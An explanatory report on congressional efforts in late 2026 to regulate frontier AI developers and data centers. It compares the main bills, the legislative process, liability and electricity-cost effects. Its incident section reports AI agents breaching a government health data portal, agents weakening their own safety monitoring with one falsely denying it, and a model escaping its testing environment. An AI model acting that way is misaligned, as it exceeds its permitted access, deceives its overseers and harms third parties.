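# The New York Times report of November 2026 on bipartisan will in Congress to regulate AI

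## What the New York Times reported and how Congress makes a law

In the last week of November 2026, the *New York Times* reported that efforts by both parties in Congress to regulate artificial intelligence were gaining momentum but still faced significant obstacles. Congress has debated AI for years without passing a law to govern the companies that build the most capable systems. The newspaper attributed the delay to the slow pace of legislating and to competition among several committees that each claim AI as their own subject. This summary of the report comes from Faisal (2026), *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, a short article that the technology site Paktechstan published on November 27. Faisal also lists bills and quotes senators but doesn't say which of these he took from the *Times*, so this section attributes only the general picture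 to the newspaper and relies on Faisal and other reporting from the same autumn for the bills and remarks that follow.

About ten weeks earlier, in mid-September, a run of grim warnings from industry leaders had given some members a new sense of urgency, according to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), just as most of them were leaving Washington until after the election. The party leaders in the House disagreed about whether Congress should regulate AI at all. Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, wanted the AI companies to regulate themselves. "They don't need the government to tell them to slow it down," he said. He ruled out a moratorium on AI development because he thought the United States would lose its edge over China. Hakeem Jeffries of New York, who leads the House Democrats, called for "decisive congressional action immediately."

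On September 29 the White House announced the Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary arrangement in which companies committed to running their own safeguards, with external audits and oversight by their boards. The same day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their writing, though the order initially kept the definition of AI already in federal law. Franzen (2026) points out in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that the accord left room for later legislation but set up no regulator with legal powers. Any member of Congress who wants binding rules therefore wants more than the accord provides.

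### The proposals

Much of the new effort concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which a few large developers usually build. Several proposals would put those developers under independent oversight, with a government agency or an approved outside examiner checking their work.

The best-known House proposal is the FRONTIER Act, from the Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts and the Republican Jay Obernolte of California. So far they have published only an outline, which they have since revised. As Faisal describes it, the bill would create an Office of AI Security inside the Commerce Department, under a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary. Developers with more than $5 billion in annual revenue would have to undergo third-party evaluations, and would face corrective orders if they left serious risks unaddressed. The Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don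 Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy published a separate outline, the SAFE AI Act, on November 19. At least two dozen House members have also formed a bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group looking for common ground among the proposals.

Other bills deal with data centers, the buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI. The concern is mostly about electricity and who pays for it. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have introduced the Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers Act, or GRID Act, which would require every new data center to use its own power source. According to E&E News' *Trump AI directive could spur congressional action on data centers*, it may be the leading bipartisan bill on the subject. Three days after the election, Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood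 of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reported that the party planned new legislation on both AI systems and data-center development.

Members of Congress who agree that AI should be regulated still disagree about how. Faisal identifies two substantive disputes. One is over whether the law should require safety testing or leave it to the companies. The other is over preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. If Congress passed an AI law with a broad preemption clause, states could no longer enforce stricter requirements on developers.

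Some of the strongest doubts that Congress can act quickly come from senators who want it to act. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, said that the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks it faces. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, made a similar complaint in a November 19 letter published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026). He wrote to Van Hollen and Chuck Schumer, who were competing to be majority leader, the senator who decides which bills reach the Senate floor, and asked for a "day-one plan for responsible regulation." His proposals included support for third-party evaluation and measures against cyber and biological risks. He also suggested that the Senate consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human direction.

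### The election and the change of control

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026. In the Senate, they took Republican seats in Iowa, Kansas, Maine, North Carolina, Ohio, South Carolina and Texas, according to the list Franzen gave the next morning. The party had not won a Senate race in Kansas since 1932. Democrats had held 47 of the 100 seats before the election, counting two independents who sit with them, so seven gains and no losses would give them 54. Two weeks later, Hickenlooper wrote in a letter that they had also won Mississippi, which would bring the total to 55, and that they "could hold as many as 56 seats," so the size of the majority was not yet settled. Any of these totals would give the party control of the Senate, but not the 60 votes that most bills need there.

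The House has 435 seats, and a majority is 218. Republicans won 220 seats in 2024 and Democrats won 215, so Democrats needed a net gain of three to take control. Franzen cites an Associated Press count showing that more than two dozen districts flipped.

None of this takes effect until the new Congress opens in January 2027. Between the election and then, the old members still vote, in what is called the lame-duck session. Republicans keep the speakership, the post of Senate majority leader and the committee chairs until that session ends, so a Republican chair who was holding back a Democratic bill in October can still hold it back in December.

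Committees get new chairs in January, which may matter as much for AI as the vote totals. The Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee said in September that the FRONTIER Act would no longer advance. The presumptive new chair is Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, and Faisal expects the incoming chairs generally to favor stronger oversight, including a duty to report incidents to Congress within 48 hours. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported on November 20 that Senate Democrats were already debating how to put guardrails in place quickly. A majority can also open investigations, bargain over spending and, in the Senate, block the president's nominees. It cannot make law without the president unless many Republicans join it, and McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional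 Democrats*, expected stiff opposition from the Trump administration.

### From introduction to law

A bill starts when a member of the House or Senate introduces it. An outline like the two that House members released in November comes before that step and has no formal standing. It lets the sponsors hear objections and find allies before they settle the wording.

The chamber then sends the bill to the committee that covers its subject, or to several if it touches several subjects. A committee may hold hearings, where witnesses testify, and then a markup, where members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. The chair decides whether to hold a markup, and most bills get no further than committee. In the Congress now ending, four bills on frontier AI stalled there. The prominent Senate bills on data centers are before the Energy and Natural Resources Committee,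 where the senior Democrat, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, has told E&E News he would welcome a markup. Heinrich said he and the Republican chair, Mike Lee of Utah, were "somewhat aligned" on the matter. Lee's office did not answer the outlet's request for comment.

AI fits this system badly because no single committee has jurisdiction over it. A bill on frontier models can touch commerce, national security and energy, and every committee with a claim can ask to review it. Faisal says these turf fights, rather than differences over policy, are what block a law. That seems too strong, since he also describes disputes over mandatory testing and preemption, and since a committee chair stopped the FRONTIER Act outright. But the rivalry does explain how a bill with supporters in both parties can wait months for a hearing.

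A bill that clears committee goes to the floor, where the whole chamber debates and votes. In the House, the majority's leaders control the schedule, and the Rules Committee usually sets how long debate lasts and which amendments members may offer. A simple majority then passes the bill. If a committee blocks a bill, members can circulate a discharge petition, which forces the bill to the floor if 218 of them sign.

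The Senate also passes bills by simple majority, but it has to end debate first. On most bills, senators can prolong debate indefinitely, which is called a filibuster, and ending debate over their objection takes 60 of the 100 votes. Senators can filibuster both the motion to take up a bill and the bill itself, so the majority may need 60 votes twice. The main exception is budget reconciliation, a procedure that limits debate, so a bill needs only a simple majority. The Senate restricts reconciliation to provisions that change federal spending or revenue, so a rule requiring safety tests of AI models would be hard to include.

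Both chambers must pass identical text. If the House and Senate versions differ, one chamber can accept the other's version, or the two can exchange amendments until their texts match. They can also appoint a conference committee of members from both chambers to write a compromise, which each chamber must then vote on. An AI bill could pass both chambers easily and still fail at this stage, for instance if the House version preempted state laws and the Senate version did not.

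The finished bill goes to the president, who has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on it. He can sign it into law or veto it by sending it back with his objections. If he does nothing while Congress is in session, the bill becomes law without his signature. If he does nothing and Congress has adjourned in a way that prevents him from returning the bill, it does not become law, and Congress cannot override him. This is called a pocket veto, and it is a particular risk for bills that pass in the final days of a Congress.

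Congress can override an ordinary veto if two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber support the bill. With every member present and voting, that means 67 senators and 290 representatives. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, Londono (2026) argues that because of the veto, only modest bills that deal with the core concerns have a chance of becoming law. He writes that members of the new Congress have an appetite for heavy regulation, while the administration wants a light touch. Londono himself favors light regulation, but his point about procedure doesn't depend on that preference. A sponsor has to write a bill that Trump will sign or recruit enough Republicans to override his veto.

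All of this must happen within a single two-year Congress. Any bill that has not become law by the end lapses, and sponsors must reintroduce it in the next Congress under a new number and restart in committee. The GRID Act will lapse in January unless it becomes law first. The rule also makes late November a reasonable time to publish an outline instead of a bill, since a bill introduced then would have only a few weeks to pass, with Republicans chairing the committees throughout.

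Sponsors who want a measure passed quickly often try to attach it to a must-pass bill, because colleagues who would vote against the measure on its own will seldom reject the whole bill over it. Congress passes must-pass bills every year, such as the defense authorization, which sets military policy, and the spending bills that keep the government running. Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, have urged Congress to use the defense authorization this way to tighten limits on chip exports.

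The Senate can also do some things by itself. In September Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, filed a resolution to create a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence with the power to subpoena company executives, their communications and their financial records. Hickenlooper also suggested a select committee in his letter. The House does not vote on such a resolution, and the president cannot veto it, but Gallego would have to file his again in January if the Senate has not adopted it by then. The committee would give senators a way to find out what AI developers are doing, but any rule that bound the developers would still have to pass both chambers and go to the president.

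## The case for independent oversight of AI developers

The companies that build frontier models now decide for themselves which dangers to test for and whether a bad result should delay a release. Supporters of independent oversight don't trust a company to make those decisions alone while it races its competitors to market. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," Representative Sara Jacobs said in her office's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy, her Republican co-sponsor, said more mildly that developers should be able to show that "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use.

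*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy plan, argues for independent oversight by comparing AI with other dangerous technologies. Nuclear facilities fall into hazard categories, each with its own required safeguards. The Pentagon stations staff inside contractors' factories to oversee weapons production. AI has no common hazard scale, and outside researchers usually get involved after something has gone wrong. Under the plan, federal agencies would publish hazard levels for AI within six months, and examiners would work inside AI companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. The comparison is weakest on measurement, because an inspector can classify a nuclear facility by the kind and amount of radioactive material it holds, but there is no agreed equivalent for an AI model. The bills in Congress avoid this problem in different ways.

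### Warnings and incidents

In September 2026, some of the gravest warnings about AI came from inside the companies developing it. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged current models low-risk. Both statements appear in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81* (2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. He called the company's culture "broken," according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

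On September 13 Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, asked whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel." In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called for a law that would put independent monitors inside every AI company. He pointed to social media, where Congress had let companies regulate themselves and, in his view, had failed. Jeffries made his call for immediate action the next day, citing what "leading AI voices" were themselves saying about slowing down. NPR reported that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic had recently supported letting independent watchdogs assess how they develop their models.

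These warnings are mostly about systems that don't exist yet. The people giving them know the work firsthand, and two quit their jobs, which is a reason to listen. But there is no record of past cases to check a figure like Hubinger's 10% against.

OpenAI's own disclosures are firmer evidence. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by October 16 the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by using software on their own. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely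 unacceptable."

On October 20, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

Members of Congress were citing such episodes as early as July, when Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had broken out of its developer's testing environment and reached systems it was never supposed to touch. An incident like that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors," she said in a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, sought to add containment rules to the FRONTIER Act. In *Lawmaker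 pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, Kelley (2026) traced the effort to an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers.

OpenAI found and published the 19 cases itself, which could be read as a sign that self-policing works. But it also chose what to publish and when, and about three months passed before the Australian government heard about the Medicare breach. The cases also don't show how often other developers' agents misbehave. Representative Zoe Lofgren of California and other senior House Democrats wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX in October to ask, Claims Journal reported. A reporting law would require developers to provide this information without Congress having to request it.

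### What the bills would require

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who are behind the GRID Act, also have a bill on testing, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It dates from September 29, 2025, and was still pending when the warnings came a year later. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week, so Hawley and Blumenthal may have been pressing for a different text that month.

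Their 2025 bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program for models trained with very large amounts of computing power, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation. Testers would try to provoke dangerous behavior, in some cases under classified conditions. A developer that didn't meet its obligations to the program could not deploy its model, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day, according to ObjectSecurity, a security company.

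The Senate bill would also require the program to draw up options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, including "potential nationalization." The energy secretary would have 360 days to send Congress a detailed plan for federal oversight based on the program's findings, so the bill is partly a way to gather evidence for a later law.

Three days after the election, Trahan's deputy chief of staff, Francis Grubar, told Reuters that Trahan would push for independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards. The revised FRONTIER Act, which she outlined on November 19, appears to be that plan. It builds on a bill that Obernolte introduced on July 23 with Trahan and four other members (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revision, though Trahan says they are still talking (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*,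 2026). Targeted News Service reported that when she released the outline, she said the full text would follow. The July bill gives more detail on how her approach would work.

It sorts developers into three tiers, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It must publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, and tell the government about critical safety incidents such as losing control of a model.
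- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must publish a safety framework and follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it has.
- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also retain a licensed verifier, which can see its unredacted records at any time.

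A developer that breaks these rules could pay up to $1 million per violation per day.

The verifier has to judge whether the company has dealt adequately with "catastrophic risk." The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with weapons that isn't publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from human control. The company's precautions are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

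Under this balancing test, a dangerous model could pass if it were useful enough, and two competent verifiers could disagree about the same model. The November revision may leave verifiers that discretion, since Hashim and colleagues say it contains no binding federal safety standards.

A new under secretary of commerce could raise the computing threshold by regulation, but the July text gives no power to lower it. So if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, some of those models could fall outside the law.

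The SAFE AI Act goes further and would place government evaluators inside the companies that build frontier models. Its sponsors, Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer, released a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. As Hashim and colleagues describe the draft, the evaluators would test each model before release and also before the company used it internally. Testing before internal use matters because an agent can do damage before any customer has seen it.

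Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say the center could, in effect, ban fully automated AI research. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs lists civil penalties for violations and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, and most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months.

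Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, published a lighter plan on July 21. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) analyzes its main oversight bill, the Secure AI Act. The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a working copy of a covered model at least 21 days before release. The White House already invites companies to submit models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release, so the bill would mainly make submission mandatory. A developer that withheld its model would get a warning and seven days to comply. After that, it would owe at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed on the market without the NSA's guidance.

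Warner's bill would cover any model that performs well, or that someone could modify to perform well, on tasks that pose serious risks to national security, the economy, or public health and safety. A federal board would design and update the evaluations. Because the bill has no computing threshold, it would catch a small but dangerous model that the FRONTIER Act might miss. But a developer may not know whether the law applies until someone has tested the model.

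In early December, Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, which would create a licensing system. Independent verification organizations would evaluate advanced models, and developers would need approval before releasing them. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law.

Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who won a Senate seat in Michigan in November, campaigned for an independent agency with the power to police AI companies. He can't introduce a bill until he takes office in January, so he hasn't yet set out in legislation which companies the agency would cover, when it would test their models or what penalties it could impose. The biggest difference between his idea and the proposals from Trahan, Schiff and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors is that they would all put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can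 fire at will. An agency outside the department might find it easier to act against the wishes of a president who dislikes binding rules.

Anthropic has sent lawmakers its own draft bill. It would let the government block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. A senator who hears a developer say it favors oversight therefore learns little about which of these bills the company could accept.

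### A failed test under each plan

Suppose a company takes in $10 billion a year and has spent more than $10 billion on AI development over the past three years. It has just finished a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and plans to release it in 30 days. An examiner finds that the model will guide a user through making a deadly pathogen, including steps that aren't public, and that the company's safeguards don't reliably prevent this. Assume each plan is law and fully in force.

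Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department's testers would report the danger. The ban on deployment and the penalty of $1 million a day apply to developers that don't meet their obligations to the program, so a company that had submitted its model and cooperated could apparently still release it.

Warner's bill would leave the choice with the company too. The NSA would send guidance on the threat, but the company could ignore it and release the model on schedule without paying a fine. It could also release the model before the NSA finished its tests. If the company had refused to hand over the model, the minimum fine of $100,000 a day would be less than half a percent of its revenue of about $27 million a day.

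Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the government could stop the model if the verifier found that it posed an "imminent" catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as one that is "present or impending." The verifier would have 72 hours to refer the case to the commerce secretary, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewing the final order would require a new finding. The company could ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. The penalty for defying the order would be up to $10 million per violation per day, more than a third of the company's daily revenue, and willful defiance would be a crime.

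If the verifier thought the danger was serious but not imminent, the company would probably still control the release. The summary of the July bill describes no other federal power to hold the model back. The corrective orders in the November revision seem to fill this gap.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the model would fail the government's own standards, and the commerce secretary could block its release. The evaluators might well have found the problem earlier, when the company first wanted to use the model internally. Under the MONITOR Act, the company would need approval, which it presumably wouldn't get. The two Trahan and Schiff bills also differ in what happens if officials do nothing. The FRONTIER Act lets the company release the model unless the secretary steps in, while the MONITOR Act keeps it in the lab until the government approves it. The powers of El-Sayed's agency would depend on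 what Congress gave it.

Much here depends on the assumption that the law is fully in force. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in March 2027, most of it would not apply until September 2028, and until then the government would have little beyond the emergency power. Hashim and colleagues call this 18-month wait the act's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. The FRONTIER Act is also slow to start, since the July text gives regulators 180 days to write the main rules and large developers at least a year to publish their safety frameworks.

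### Liability

Testing is meant to prevent harm, while liability is the legal duty to pay for harm after it happens. According to Grubar, Trahan plans a companion bill to clarify that companies can be legally responsible when their AI systems cause harm. Responsibility is unsettled because an agent may do something that neither its developer nor its user told it to do. Someone who sues for negligence usually has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and the company can respond that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did.

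The SAFE AI Act makes developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If an agent broke into a hospital's records while working on an unrelated task, the hospital could sue the developer. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* identifies a gap in defense work, where legal protections written for traditional military equipment can shield AI companies whose models fail.

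A developer that expects to pay for damage has a reason to look for dangers that no examiner has thought of. The main reason to want testing as well is that the threat of a lawsuit deters catastrophic harms less effectively, because a company can't pay out more than it has.

The July FRONTIER Act would also protect verifiers from most lawsuits over the harms they assess, except in cases of death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, according to PolicyRisk (2026). The protection might persuade skilled firms to take on the work, since one missed danger could otherwise bankrupt them, but it would also remove one of their reasons to be careful.

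### Whether the examiners could do the job

Even supporters concede that few outside organizations could do this work today. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that an independent private market for checking AI systems doesn't exist yet and will probably take time to develop. It therefore proposes that the government do the checking first and gradually hand the work over to private firms it has approved. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) examined a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June and found that some of the necessary test methods don't exist and that the supply of evaluators limits how fast systems can be checked before release.

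The SAFE AI Act relies on government evaluators from the start, while the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts depend on a private market for evaluators forming. Neither approach removes the shortage of qualified examiners, because the government would have to hire from the same small pool of experts as the developers. The July FRONTIER Act would partly address this by requiring applicants for a verifier's license to document their staff's technical qualifications, and by letting them subcontract specialized parts of an assessment while remaining responsible for all of it. Some evidence about the supply of examiners may come soon, since the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

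The FRONTIER Act lets the developer choose its own verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to keep its client happy. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave high ratings to mortgage securities whose issuers were paying them. Leading AI companies have proposed a self-regulatory organization modeled on the one that oversees stockbrokers, which would be even closer to the industry. King & Spalding cites reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed the idea with companies. Such an organization would provide independent oversight only if someone other than the companies controlled it.

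The July text of the U.S. House bill has several defenses against this. A verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry and report where its money comes from. It can also lose its license if a model it has verified turns out not to be acceptably safe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This last rule is probably the most useful, because a lenient verifier would risk its license. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. But the bill would also exempt the verifiers' reports from public-records requests, so outsiders would have trouble telling a strict verifier from a lax one, though Congress would get a yearly report on the verifiers' independence.

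The hardest objection is that tests may miss dangers. A test can show that a model will do something harmful, but a clean result doesn't prove that it never will, especially if the model behaves differently when it is being watched. The July bill allows for this to some extent. Its list of reportable incidents includes cases where a model, outside a planned test, deceives its developer to get around controls. Verifiers would keep assessing a company's precautions after a model's release, and could lose their licenses if technology made their methods obsolete. Emergency orders could apply to a model already in use. With these provisions, supporters need only believe that outsiders with access would catch some things a company misses, and would learn of trouble sooner than the Australian government did.

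Testing can also cause the harm it is supposed to prevent. The system that Houchin described escaped from a test environment. Warner's 21-day rule would do nothing about such an escape because it applies only when a model is about to go on the market. Evaluators working inside the company might notice an escape as it happened, but preventing one would take rules on how developers contain their models during testing, which Subramanyam wanted to add.

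## The case for limiting data-center construction

Proposals to limit data centers deal with the buildings and electricity behind AI models, whereas independent examiners would look at what a model can do. Some supporters of limits want to protect the people who live near a data center or share an electricity grid with it, and others want to slow AI itself.

A measure can hold down electricity bills without reducing the risks from AI, and vice versa. A company could train a dangerous model in a desert data center that ran on its own solar panels and added nothing to other customers' bills. A data center that only stored photographs could raise its neighbors' bills without advancing AI.

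In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, proposed the strictest bill, a nationwide moratorium on new data-center construction. Their announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, 2026), calls for both slowing AI "to give democracy a chance to catch up" and keeping data centers from raising electricity prices or harming communities. Pallone has also called for a moratorium, but only until data centers no longer threaten air, water and power bills. *Voters want relief from rising power bills* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called after the election for a different pause, on "advanced AI development."

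### How a data center can raise other customers' bills

A typical AI data center uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, according to *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (Daly, 2026). Serving one can require new power plants, transmission lines and local transformers, as Representative Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, explained in *Ratepayer Protection Act Remarks July 21 2026*. The utility pays for these upfront and recovers the money, with interest and usually a profit, through its customers' rates over many years. State regulators approve the rates and decide how to divide the cost among households, businesses and industry. Under traditional rates everyone shares the cost of infrastructure, according to testimony in Roll Call's *Trump touts push to contain AI energy costs* (2026), so households may pay for equipment that mainly serves a data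 center.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a utility has 400,000 household customers and spends $200 million a year on its plants and lines, or $500 per household. A new data center uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, and the utility has to build a plant and lines that add $80 million a year. If the regulator divides the new total of $280 million by electricity use, the data center pays a fifth of it, or $56 million, and each household pays $560. The data center pays $24 million less than it costs to serve, and each household pays an extra $60 a year to cover the difference.

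If the additions cost $40 million a year, the total would be $240 million and each household's bill would fall to $480, because the data center would help pay for existing plants and lines. So a big new customer raises other people's bills only if it costs more to serve, per unit of electricity, than existing customers do. This is most likely where the grid has no spare capacity.

The utility also has to build before the data center opens. If the company cancels or leaves after the utility has spent the money, the 400,000 households have to cover the full $280 million, or $700 each. Even when nothing goes wrong, customers may start paying early, because regulators can let utilities collect financing costs during construction, according to an analysis by Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy quoted by Jones (2026) in *This Is Chuck Schumer’s Flimsy Excuse for Supporting Data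 Center Bill*.

Some of the increase comes through regional markets, however state regulators divide costs. Several regions have a capacity market, which pays the owners of power plants to be available when demand peaks. Buyers in the same area generally pay the same price, and the most expensive plant the area needs sets that price. If data centers add demand faster than anyone builds plants, the price rises for every buyer.

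Suppose the 400,000 households need 1,000 megawatts of capacity, and data centers across the region push the price from $50,000 to $90,000 per megawatt per year. The households' annual cost would rise from $50 million to $90 million, or another $100 each. They would owe that even if every data center had paid for its own lines and share of capacity. To prevent the increase, someone has to add supply, or the data centers have to use less power at peak times.

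### The evidence on bills, water and jobs

Gioino cites a Bloomberg analysis that found that wholesale electricity prices rose by as much as 267% in five years near some data centers. Wholesale electricity is only part of a household's bill. If the five years began during the pandemic, when demand was low, some of the rise was prices recovering.

Gioino also cites an estimate by Cornell researchers that data-center operators cover only about 38% of the infrastructure costs linked to their growth. If the data center in the example covered 38% of the $80 million and contributed nothing else, each household would pay $124 more a year.

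In a June speech, Pallone said the mid-Atlantic grid operator estimated that customers had paid over $9 billion the previous year for the electricity that data centers need (House Energy and Commerce Democrats, *Pallone Calls for National AI Data Center Moratorium at Energy Subcommittee Markup*, 2026). He didn't say how much of that came from households and how much from the data centers themselves.

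He also said that electricity prices nationwide were 18% higher than when Trump took office. That figure includes every cause of higher prices, such as fuel and repairs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of data centers. Even Van Hollen, who wants strict rules, calls data centers "not the only factor," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Bill to Offset Data Centers' Impact on Energy Costs Introduced* (2026). PYMNTS reports that the industry denies any responsibility for rising prices. The Cornell estimate makes that denial hard to accept, though neither it nor the Bloomberg figure shows how much a typical household has lost.

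The pressure on the grid will probably grow. Data centers used about 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023, and the Energy Department expected them to use 6.7% to 12% by 2028, according to Edwards (2026), in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*. Pallone cited a newer report from Berkeley Lab, which estimates that the share could exceed 15% by 2030.

Pallone described neighbors' complaints about constant noise and light. He also mentioned reports that officials had approved data centers without any analysis of their water use, even in places short of water, but he gave no figures for water use. If officials are skipping the analysis, a town can't know whether its supply is at risk. That is a good reason to require an analysis before approval, but it doesn't show that most data centers use too much water.

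Building-trades unions see data centers as a source of work, and in *Rep. Pallone Pushes Data Center Moratorium; GP McManus Responds* (2026), the pipefitters' union, UA, promised to protect its members' jobs. But most construction workers leave when the building is finished, and running it usually takes far fewer people, so a single total for both kinds of job would exaggerate what a town gains in the long run. The moratorium bill would require quarterly federal reports that count temporary and permanent jobs separately and give each data center's water use. These reports would be worth having even without a moratorium.

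### The federal bills

In the mildest proposal, Representatives Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, and Don Beyer want the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission and wholesale electricity sales, to hold a conference with grid operators and report on how to protect customers. *Trump wants to move on data centers. Not so much Congress* (Davidson and Portuondo, 2026) also describes the DATA Act, from the Arkansas Republican Tom Cotton, which would loosen federal rules for data centers that build their own power supply but would not require any company to do so.

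**Ratepayer protection.** Most of the other bills aim to keep other customers from paying to serve data centers. The Ratepayer Protection Act, which Castor sponsors with the Colorado Republican Gabe Evans, applies to customers that need at least 100 megawatts, according to The Ripon Advance's *Ratepayer Protection Act led by Evans targets power bill increases*. It would have each state consider a rule making those customers pay the "full, incremental cost" of their service, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Ratepayer Protection Act Advances from House Committee on Energy and Commerce*. In the example, that cost is the whole $80 million.

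States would have a year to begin considering the rule and two years to finish, and they could then reject it. The bill builds on a pledge that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI made to the White House to cover their own energy costs.

The House passed the voluntary ratepayer protection bill 417–3. In September, Heinrich blocked an attempt to pass it quickly in the Senate and offered a stricter measure, as CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* reported. A vote to take it up failed 57–43 on September 30, three votes short. Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026) quotes Schumer calling it "toothless." John Thune of South Dakota, the Republican majority leader, accused Democrats of denying his party a win before the election. Election politics may well have played a part, but Schumer's objection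 was accurate, since a state could comply by holding a hearing and changing nothing.

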